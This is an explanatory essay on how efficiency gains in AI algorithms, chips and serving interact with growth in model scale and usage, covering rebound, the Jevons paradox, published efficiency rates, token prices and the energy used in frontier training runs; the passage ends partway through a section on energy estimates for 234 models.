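# Efficiency gains in AI, growth in scale, and optimising the full model development cycle

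## What would it mean for growth to cancel an efficiency gain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn from data, and both training and using them take large amounts of computing. This uses electricity, mostly in data centres, where companies run thousands of machines together. Engineers have steadily reduced the computing and energy needed for a given result. Over the same years, the industry has built larger models, put them to more uses and consumed more electricity in total.

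The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy per AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold a year, while data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025. Both can be true because total energy use rises if each task takes a tenth of the energy but people run more than ten times as many tasks. Whether people run more tasks because each one uses less energy is a separate question, though writers on AI and energy often treat the two as one.

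### From raw data to daily use

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022), a study of computing at Meta, divides the model development cycle into four stages: data, experimentation, training and inference. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, go through all four.

In the data stage, developers gather text from web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. In the experimentation stage, researchers test many designs at a time in small models and short runs, and abandon most of them. In Meta's research cluster, half of these runs took 1.5 GPU-days or less, though a few very large ones took more than 500. A GPU-day is one graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, working for a day. The winning design goes into the final training run, which adjusts the model's parameters,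 the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. In the serving stage, also called inference, the finished model answers users or other programs, and each answer requires further computing.

These stages recur at different rates. A chatbot's developer may carry out one final training run for each version of the model, while every question adds to the computing used for serving. Meta, by contrast, retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week.

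### Where a saving can come from

Algorithmic efficiency means reaching the same quality with less computing, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point). *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Meta, gives the example of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B outperformed the older GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on a variety of tasks and used about one twenty-fourth of the energy. It also ran on newer chips, so better algorithms and training choices account for only part of the energy difference.

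Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy. For GPUs, the theoretical figure doubles every three to four years, according to the same paper. Actual efficiency is lower when utilisation is low, because chips still draw power while they wait for data or work. In 2022, most experiments at Meta used their GPUs at only 30–50% of capacity. The data centre building adds overhead, measured as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy that enters the data centre divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres, which means that cooling and power conversion use nine units of energy for every hundred used for computing.

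Google has measured how much energy these parts use in its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic, and the building's overhead used about 0.02 Wh each. Eliminating the building's overhead entirely would therefore save only about 8%.

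Efficiency gains of different kinds multiply. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. It attributes a factor of 23 to changes to the models and a factor of 1.4 to better utilisation, which together give a factor of about 32, nearly the whole fall. These are Google's figures for its own product, and they cover only serving.

Reducing computation does not always reduce energy use proportionally. In *Efficiency is Not Enough*, Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023) examined 423,624 image-recognition networks from a benchmark that lists the training energy of each. Networks of equal size differed widely in training time, and neither size nor training time reliably predicted energy use. Some design choices, such as the type of activation function, add computation without adding parameters. Pruning, which deletes a network's least useful connections, reduces the number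 of operations but may increase energy use because chips handle the resulting gaps poorly.

The carbon emitted for a given amount of energy depends on the electricity grid. Wright and colleagues compared Denmark, London and Edinburgh from 2019 to 2023 and found very different average emissions per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Emissions also varied widely from hour to hour, so the same training run could emit far more at one time than at another. Reported emissions also depend on accounting rules. Elsworth and colleagues multiply the 0.24 Wh by 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh to get an operational footprint, from running the machines, of 0.023 grams. They add an embodied footprint of 0.010 grams, mainly from making the machines. The 94 grams include a credit for the clean electricity that Google buys. At the 345 grams per kWh that Google reports before that credit, the same computing and energy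 use would have an operational footprint of about 0.083 grams.

### Work, unit energy and scale

The arithmetic behind the opening puzzle is a single multiplication:

total energy = amount of work × unit energy

Unit energy is the energy used for one fixed piece of work, such as a query or a training run to a set quality. An imaginary service answers 1 million queries a day at 1 Wh each, so it consumes 1,000 kWh a day. Its engineers then cut the unit energy to 0.1 Wh. If the number of queries stayed the same, daily consumption would drop to 100 kWh, a saving of 900 kWh. The table shows daily consumption if the number of queries grows instead.

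| Growth in work | Queries per day | Total energy per day | Change in total | Share of the 900 kWh saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 million | 500 kWh | −50% | 44% |
| 10-fold | 10 million | 1,000 kWh | none | 100% |
| 20-fold | 20 million | 2,000 kWh | +100% | 211% |

The break-even point is the inverse of the fall in energy per unit of work, so tenfold growth cancels a fall to a tenth. The world's data centres came close to break-even in the 2010s. Wu and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, cite an estimate that between 2010 and 2018 the number of computing instances (roughly, separate virtual machines running on servers) rose by 550%, to 6.5 times its earlier level, while energy use rose by 6%. Energy per instance therefore fell to about a sixth, and growth slightly more than cancelled the saving.

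The identity works only with a mean, and published figures are often something else. Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, for example, is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, including some very long ones and some sent to little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median describes a typical prompt fairly, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably give too low a total, because it doesn't reflect how much energy the heavy prompts use.

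Total work can also grow without any increase in the number of queries, because individual tasks become larger. "Model scale" here covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computing per training run and the computing per answer. By a standard approximation, training a conventional language model takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for every token of training data, and answering takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for every token the model reads or writes.

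Any of the four can grow while another stays the same. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both come in a version with 70 billion parameters, but the newer one has a training carbon footprint more than six times as large. Wu and colleagues attribute this to more training text and a longer context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. A larger model can also produce less carbon in training. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, many times as many as GPT-3, but Wu and colleagues noted in 2022 that its training produced significantly less carbon. Only a small part of that network processes each token. Computing per answer can also rise without any change to the model. An agent, a program that has a model work through a task in many steps, calls on the model repeatedly, and the IEA estimates that such uses can take hundreds or thousands of times the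 energy of a simple text query. An agent's task therefore has to be counted in the identity as many units of work, because otherwise the number of queries looks stable while consumption rises.

### Offset, rebound and backfire

The last column of the table measures offset: growth in the amount of work that cancels some or all of a saving per unit, whatever caused the growth. Rebound is narrower. It is the part of an expected saving that is lost because the efficiency gain itself raised demand:

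rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Both savings are measured against the energy people would have used without the gain. The expected saving is calculated as if people did the same amount of work with the new technique as without it. The actual saving also accounts for the energy used by any extra work the gain induces. When rebound exceeds 100%, the actual saving is negative, meaning the efficiency gain has raised total energy use. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

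Wright and colleagues describe a case many researchers will recognise. Someone improves a model so that a training run needs one GPU instead of two and takes half the time, which cuts its energy use to roughly a quarter, and then uses the freed GPU time to run more experiments. Suppose the researcher had planned 20 trial runs at 4 kWh each, or 80 kWh in all. At 1 kWh per run, the same plan takes 20 kWh, an expected saving of 60 kWh. If the researcher does 40 runs instead, consumption is 40 kWh, the actual saving is 40 kWh and the rebound is 33%. With 100 runs, consumption reaches 100 kWh, so the actual saving is −20 kWh and the rebound is 133%, which is backfire. The cause is clear in this example because the researcher had planned 20 runs and added more once each run needed less time and hardware.

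The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the original argument in *The Coal Question* (1865). He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption. He started from the same kind of multiplication, in which the coal an industry burns is the number of works times the average consumption of each. If blast furnaces need less coal for the same yield, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron falls, demand for it grows, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its earlier level, and total consumption then rose tenfold. He made an exception for coal fires in the home, about a third of British consumption, where he expected most of any saving to last. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can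 Increase Energy Use*, restate the argument in terms of two opposing effects. Each unit of output needs less fuel, but cheaper output sells in larger quantities. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly buyers respond to price.

Jevons wrote that the tenfold increase "followed" the saving, which is accurate because the word describes only the order of events. The Scottish figures establish offset. Establishing rebound would also require knowing how much iron Scotland would have made with the old furnaces, since railways and shipbuilding were increasing demand for iron anyway.

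In the imaginary query service, queries grew tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million a day, and total energy returned to 1,000 kWh, so the offset is 100%. Suppose 8 million of those queries would have come even at the old 1 Wh, because the model had improved and more people had heard of it. Without the efficiency gain, the service would have used 8,000 kWh. The expected saving is 7,200 kWh and the actual saving is 7,000 kWh, so the rebound is less than 3%. If demand would instead have stayed at 1 million, the rebound is 100%. An electricity meter would show the same reading in both cases. Backfire would require the efficiency gain by itself to multiply the work more than tenfold, on top of any growth from other causes.

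Much of the literature on AI does not establish whether efficiency gains caused the growth in use. Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that Meta's engineers had cut the operational power footprint of AI by 28.5% over two years while the company's total electricity demand for AI kept rising, and they called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But the same pattern would appear if Meta had been going to expand its use of AI anyway. *Beyond Efficiency* also says that efficiency "encouraged higher uses", and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the causal claim for computing as a whole. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) is more careful. It says that a more efficient model does not imply lower total consumption, and that an increase is highly plausible. It also notes that forecasts in the early 2000s of runaway energy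 use by computers did not come true.

Bitcoin shows how far the two readings can diverge. The computers that maintain this digital currency compete for a reward by making huge numbers of guesses. Blair Fix's *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) reports that guesses per unit of energy have risen a millionfold since 2010, as has the network's energy use, and treats this as a spectacular backfire. In the simplified model of Hull and Sattath, however, operators spend the entire value of the reward on electricity, so their consumption depends on the reward's value and the price of electricity. In this model, a more efficient chip makes more guesses with the same amount of electricity. The rebound is exactly 100%, which leaves energy use unchanged, so efficiency gains cannot explain its growth. The more likely cause is the rise in bitcoin's price, from less than a dollar in 2010 to tens of thousands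 of dollars in 2024.

Backfire is hard to establish for other technologies too, even when efficiency and total use have both risen. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed the research and found little support for backfire overall, though they considered the effects on whole economies, through innovation and growth, poorly understood.

Those are the effects that Jevons had most in mind, and they are hard to fit into the formula. The first steam pump, Thomas Savery's, wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons remarked that it burned no coal because it would have burned too much. When the old technique was too expensive to use at all, the expected saving is zero and a percentage of it has no meaning, yet all the coal that later engines burned depended on their greater efficiency. Some of today's AI agents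 may be a similar case. At the energy per token of a few years ago, few people would have let a program run for hours on one task, so there is no earlier consumption from which to calculate a saving.

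## How fast is AI becoming more efficient?

Researchers measure algorithmic gains in FLOPs needed to reach a fixed score, hardware gains in operations per watt, and serving gains in watt-hours per prompt. Published rates range from about a third a year for chips to 33-fold in a single year for Google's assistant, and several rates for algorithms are based on limited data.

### Algorithms: equal quality from less computing

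The usual measure of better training methods is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computing needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a certain score and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is 4. "Method" here means everything except the amount of computing, including network design, the training procedure and the choice between a larger model and more data.

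Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). From hundreds of published models, they concluded that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, and that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred the total from performance trends rather than by adding up the gains from particular inventions, so it remained unclear which inventions were responsible.

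In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the efficiency gains from individual components of a small language model with 3.6 million parameters. In tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and recorded how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token. Most of the gains were small. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it. The optimiser AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67× over an older one, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over the course of training, made less than 5% difference.

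Earlier studies generally assumed that separate gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement make a sixfold one. In these experiments, the combined gains were smaller than that. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older type of network, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured gain of the complete modern model over the older network was only 7.9×. For four changes made since 2017, the prediction was 3.55× and the measured gain 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern model than it did alongside components from its own period, so testing old components one at a time in a modern model exaggerates what their replacements contributed.

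The researchers could not test everything, so they took some estimates from the literature. These were gains of about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, about 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With all of these included, the total gain at small scale was still less than 100×, far below 22,000×.

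### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by treating the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the computing budget, C, instead of a single number. They define f(C) so that

performance of the old method with C = performance of the new method with C ÷ f(C)

If f(C) is constant, the new method saves the same proportion for everyone. If it rises with C, the largest developers save the most.

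They tested this on the biggest change of the period. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that process text one token after another and carry a running memory forward. Transformers, which process the tokens of a passage in parallel and relate each to the others, then displaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

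loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent α sets how quickly extra computing brings the loss down towards that floor, and is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Because the Transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows as the target gets harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. This increase follows from the two exponents. Solving both equations for the same loss shows that the ratio grows with about the fourth power of the factor by which the excess loss falls, so going from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies it by about 3.6. At the computing budgets of 2017, the gap is roughly 77×.

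A Transformer with its post-2017 components reverted had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so these smaller changes, unlike the larger ones, save a similar proportion of compute at every size.

Another gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide a computing budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model, so that ten times the computing would mean about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that both should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Following the older rule wastes little computing at moderate budgets and more as budgets grow.

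Extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the gains are 352× from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7× from the better division of the budget, and 2.6× from everything else, or about 3,360× together. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes that depend on size make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Their total is still short of the 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

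The total depends heavily on the exponents. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves must be extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach a 2023 model. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every case. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000× estimate, raises the same problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho was discussing an earlier version of the experiments, which extrapolated to more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOPs. Other evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also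 found a steeper curve for Transformers, in speech models, but several studies found that changing the architecture barely alters the slope.

If some gains do appear only at large scale, efficiency gains depend partly on growth in scale. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. If f(C) is rising, that growth increases the measured gain even without new inventions. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow progress in efficiency as well as growth in scale. Developers who train only small models have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts every two years) would have brought.

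This makes the large multipliers awkward to use in calculating rebound, because the expected saving assumes that the amount of work stays the same. For someone who kept training small models, the relevant gain from Transformers was about 8×. The 3,360× figure compares a real 2023 model with a hypothetical LSTM that nobody was going to train and that would have needed thousands of times as much computing.

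The choice of baseline has a similar effect on rates of progress. Measured against LSTMs, the compute-equivalent gain of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with a larger budget than the last, grows by about 63% a year. The same models have a constant 2× gain over ordinary Transformers, so their rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

### How fast algorithms are improving now

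Most annual estimates set this problem aside. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. This allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOPs) + b

where k is the capability that extra computing buys and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about 6× a year.

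The result is sensitive to k, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. Llama 2's value gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1's gives 20×. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got 9×, and other ways of fitting the data gave central estimates from 2.7× to 20×. All of these estimates assume that k is fixed, which the LSTM experiments contradict. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that computing requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOPs than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

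Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained old recipes instead of relying on statistical estimates. They combined published model designs and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0× and better model designs gave 3.7×. Moving from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 44×, so here too it overstates the combined gain.

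Patel and Han's rate is low partly because their runs are small. They point out that much work on model design made large runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. The 12.0× gain from data, by contrast, might shrink at the frontier, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from careful filtering, whereas a large one can absorb poorer text. They also left out synthetic data, which other models generate.

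Epoch AI's review found published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess is about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. This covers the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, which most estimates miss. Ho is uneasy about the figure because, at 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data and gains that depend on scale explain much of this, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training budgets, which supports the data explanation. Ho also accepts that the 2024 estimate may be badly off. It was based on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, and the researcher Parker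 Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

| Estimate | Basis | Fall in training computing for equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8× a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 along the trend in notable models' computing budgets | about 2.1× a year |
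| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores and training budgets | about 6× a year (1–50×) |
| Patel and Han | Retrained designs and data of 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.57× a year |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, including later training | about 10× a year (2–50×) |

Efficiency at the frontier is probably improving several-fold a year, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure. These rates measure FLOPs rather than energy, and some improvements save energy without changing the number of FLOPs. FlashAttention, for instance, performs one of the Transformer's main operations while moving less data in and out of memory, so it runs faster and uses less energy for the same arithmetic. The rates also don't show whether developers used the gains to spend less on training or to train bigger models.

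### Chips: a third more work per joule each year

Hardware has improved more slowly but more predictably. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the gain in performance per watt of leading AI processors at 30–40% a year over the past decade. The comparison covers Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs, from the P100 to the B300, and several generations of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips designed for AI. At that pace, efficiency doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years, faster than the three to four years that Wu and colleagues gave for GPUs. Differences in the chips and number formats chosen can easily produce such a gap. The IEA adds that the gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing, because manufacturers are finding it harder to shrink transistors.

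A chip uses less energy on shorter numbers, so efficiency comparisons depend on the number format. Nvidia's data sheets give the A100, from 2020, a peak of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers at 400 watts. The H100, from 2022, reaches 989 trillion at up to 700 watts, which is 1.8 times as many operations per watt, or an improvement of about 34% a year. The H100 can also work with 8-bit floating-point numbers, at twice the speed. Comparing its 8-bit figure with the A100's 16-bit figure gives an improvement of 3.6×, of which a factor of 2 comes from halving the length of the numbers. That saving is real if the model's answers are as good with the shorter numbers, but it is hard to repeat indefinitely, because a number can lose only so many bits before the errors become noticeable.

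These are peak figures, and working systems fall short of them. The IEA reports that moving data between chips and memory uses a growing share of AI systems' energy. Efficiency also depends on how heavily the chips are used. Elsworth and colleagues found that AI chips used 0.14 Wh per median Gemini prompt across all of Google's data centres, but 0.10 Wh in the most efficient tenth, where the chips were busier. Raising the average to the level of the best tenth would save as much energy as a year's progress in chip design.

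Other parts of the data centre have also become more efficient, though some have little room left to improve. Google says its data centres deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years ago, an increase of about 43% a year. The IEA calculates that lowering PUE from 1.6, typical of older sites, to 1.2 cuts total energy use by about a quarter. This is a one-time gain, because PUE cannot go below 1, and Google's is already 1.09. Cooling systems and location are hard to change after construction, so inefficient buildings stay in use for years.

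Newer AI chips do far more work per joule, but each chip also draws more power. Nvidia's chips drew around 400 watts each in the 2020 generation and draw 1,000 watts each in the Blackwell generation. Manufacturers also pack more chips into each rack, so a data centre full of the newer ones needs a much larger electricity supply.

### Serving: energy per prompt

Software and hardware gains combine when a model is served to users, and Google's study of Gemini is the most detailed measurement of them. The study covers the main model's machines, the smaller models that sort, rank and route prompts, and the building's overhead. It leaves out the external network, the user's own device, data storage and all training. Google measured the electricity at the machines' power supplies and divided it by the number of prompts.

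Estimates of energy per prompt depend considerably on what they include. Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by AI chips running at high utilisation. Elsworth and colleagues get 0.10 Wh per median prompt by that method, compared with 0.24 Wh by their broader one. Outside Google, two measurement projects differed by a factor of six on the energy per query of the same Llama model. Comparing estimates from different studies can therefore make a change of method look like a gain in efficiency. A well-known 2023 estimate was about 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 query, and a 2025 estimate was about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. The tenfold drop reflects newer models and chips, but also different assumptions about prompt length and hardware. OpenAI reported 0.34 Wh per average query but did not say what that figure included.

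Google's 33-fold reduction between May 2024 and May 2025 at least uses one method throughout. Since changes to the models and better utilisation account for nearly all of it, almost nothing is left for newer chips. Elsworth and colleagues name the likely causes without dividing the models' factor of 23 among them:

- Mixture-of-experts designs activate only a small part of the model for each prompt.
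- Quantisation stores and processes numbers in fewer bits.
- Distillation trains a small model, such as Gemini Flash, to imitate a large one.
- Speculative decoding has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together instead of producing them one by one.

Smaller models also let each chip handle more prompts at once. Google moves models between machines as demand shifts so that fewer machines sit idle.

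How Google defines the median affects what the 33-fold figure means. Elsworth and colleagues calculate each model's average energy per prompt, rank the models by that average, and take as the median the average of the model that handles the middle prompt. If Google moves enough traffic from a large model to a small one, the median can drop sharply and quickly even if no model becomes more efficient. The saving is real, because users still get an answer for less energy. But the measure doesn't hold the quality or length of answers constant, and it gives little information about the energy that the largest models need. The reduction also implies a starting point of about 8 Wh in May 2024, which left a lot of room for improvement, while another 33-fold fall would bring the median to 0.007 Wh.

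The IEA's general claim that energy per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year is harder to account for. The rates it cites for algorithms and chips do not reach tenfold even when multiplied, and a gain in training carries over only partly to serving. Under Chinchilla scaling, a method that cuts training computing to a quarter halves both the parameters and the data, and the computing per answer halves with the parameters. By that rule, a gain of 2.8× a year in training gives a gain of about 1.7× in serving, which better chips raise to 2.2–2.4×. The rest has to come from distillation, quantisation, fuller use of machines and other work on serving. Google's results show that these can deliver a factor of ten or more in a good year, but not that the whole industry achieves this every year.

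A falling energy figure for one kind of task also doesn't reflect the mix of tasks. The IEA compared several kinds on standard hardware, counting only the energy used by GPUs. A language model with 70 billion parameters used about 0.05 Wh for a text answer, and 7.6 Wh with reasoning turned on, when it wrote out long intermediate steps first. A moderate agent task, with four to six such reasoning calls in a row, used around 50 Wh, though this is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The benchmark runs less efficiently than a commercial service would. Still, reasoning increased the energy used per answer by a factor of about 150, which is larger than the factor by which Google reduced its energy use per answer in its best year.

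### Why prices say little about energy

Companies seldom publish energy figures, but they do publish prices, usually in dollars per million tokens. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the lowest price for reaching certain performance milestones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the annual declines for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest declines were the most recent at the time, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

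Prices for a given class of product have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Unlike prices at fixed capability, these figures don't account for improvements in the models, and an economy model from 2026 is far more capable than one from 2023. Du also reports a 600-fold fall in token prices from 2020 to 2026. Halving every 1.10 years would give only about a 44-fold fall over that period, so the larger figure probably also reflects the arrival of cheaper classes of model.

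Token prices set a rough ceiling on the energy used per token, because a seller that isn't making a loss must charge enough to cover the electricity. They are a poor guide to changes below that ceiling, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and uses 1 kWh of electricity at 8 cents. Electricity is then 4% of the price. If engineers halved the energy use and nothing else changed, the price would drop by 2%. If chips became plentiful and the hourly rate fell to $1, the price of a token would halve with no energy saved.

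Competition can also lower prices, because sellers may accept thinner margins or take losses to win customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* interprets a more than tenfold fall in price at equal performance, between April 2023 and March 2025, as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. They looked only at open models, which any company can host, so that competition keeps margins low, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of around 3× a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which is close to the older estimates for training and far below the headline falls in price.

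Even if token prices tracked energy use perfectly, they would not show how much energy an answer takes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, so the cost of an answer can rise while the price per token falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts that new and harder tasks have a high cost per use at first, but argues that the cost of any given capability then drops quickly. By then, many users have switched to a more capable model that writes more tokens.

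## Have training runs used less energy as they became more efficient?

The largest training runs have used more energy every year, even though each operation takes less. Since 2020, developers have increased the computation in a frontier run about fivefold a year, while energy efficiency has improved less than twofold a year. But training a model of fixed quality takes less energy every year.

### Computing, power and cost at the frontier

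Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and about a 10,000-fold increase in all.

The cost of training has risen by 3.5× a year, more slowly than the 5× annual growth in computing. Cheaper computing roughly explains the difference. These rates imply that computing per dollar has grown 1.43× a year, close to the growth of about 1.49× a year since 2023 in the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower cost growth over an earlier period, 2.4× a year from 2016, with the price of the hardware spread over its working life. In their breakdown for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff were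 the largest expenses, and energy was only 2–6% of the total. Such a small energy expense gives developers little reason to avoid larger runs.

Power, the rate at which a run uses energy, has also grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 2.1× a year, based on 45 models that were each among the ten largest when they came out. Training GPT-3 drew about 4.8 megawatts in 2020, and training xAI's Grok 3 drew about 110 megawatts in 2025. That is a 23-fold rise in power for a 1,100-fold rise in computing.

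Epoch AI attributes the gap between computing and power to three changes over ten years: a 12-fold gain in hardware efficiency, an 8-fold gain from shorter number formats and a 4-fold increase in the length of training runs. Longer runs reduce power but not energy. A developer who spreads the same work over four times as many days needs a quarter of the chips at any moment, but those chips still perform every operation. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, expresses the relationship in a formula that amounts to:

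energy per run = power × duration = operations ÷ operations per joule

Frontier training runs have used more energy despite efficiency gains, with growth of about 2.9× a year by two estimates based on published rates. The first multiplies growth in power by growth in duration. Power has grown 2.1× a year, and Epoch AI finds that runs have grown about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, which gives 2.9×. The second divides growth in computation, which is 5× a year, by growth in efficiency. Leading AI chips do about 1.4× as many operations per joule each year, and number formats with fewer bits have added an 8-fold gain over ten years, or 1.23× a year. Together these improve efficiency by 1.72× a year, and 5 ÷ 1.72 is also 2.9. The exact match is partly luck, because the rates cover different years and groups of models. Other published values would give anything from about 2.3× to 4×.

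Energy use per frontier training run has roughly tripled each year. Without efficiency gains, the same growth in computing would have multiplied it by five each year. Efficiency would have had to improve fivefold every year to keep energy use constant, and improvements in chips alone take almost five years to produce that gain.

The power needed for training may soon grow faster than it has so far. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around 2027. After that, more computing would require more chips at once. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts, though the forecast does not model whether utilities could supply that much.

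### Energy estimates for 234 models

Frontier trends describe only the largest runs. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) studied the broader group of models that Epoch AI's database classes as notable, for example for advancing the state of the art or having a large influence on the field. The database listed 897 such models, 234 of which had enough information to estimate how many hours the chips had worked. Just over half of the 234 process language or speech.

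For 131 models, the database gave both the training time and the number of chips, so Morand and colleagues multiplied the two. For the other 103, they worked back from the amount of computing:

GPU-hours = training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per GPU-hour × 0.27)

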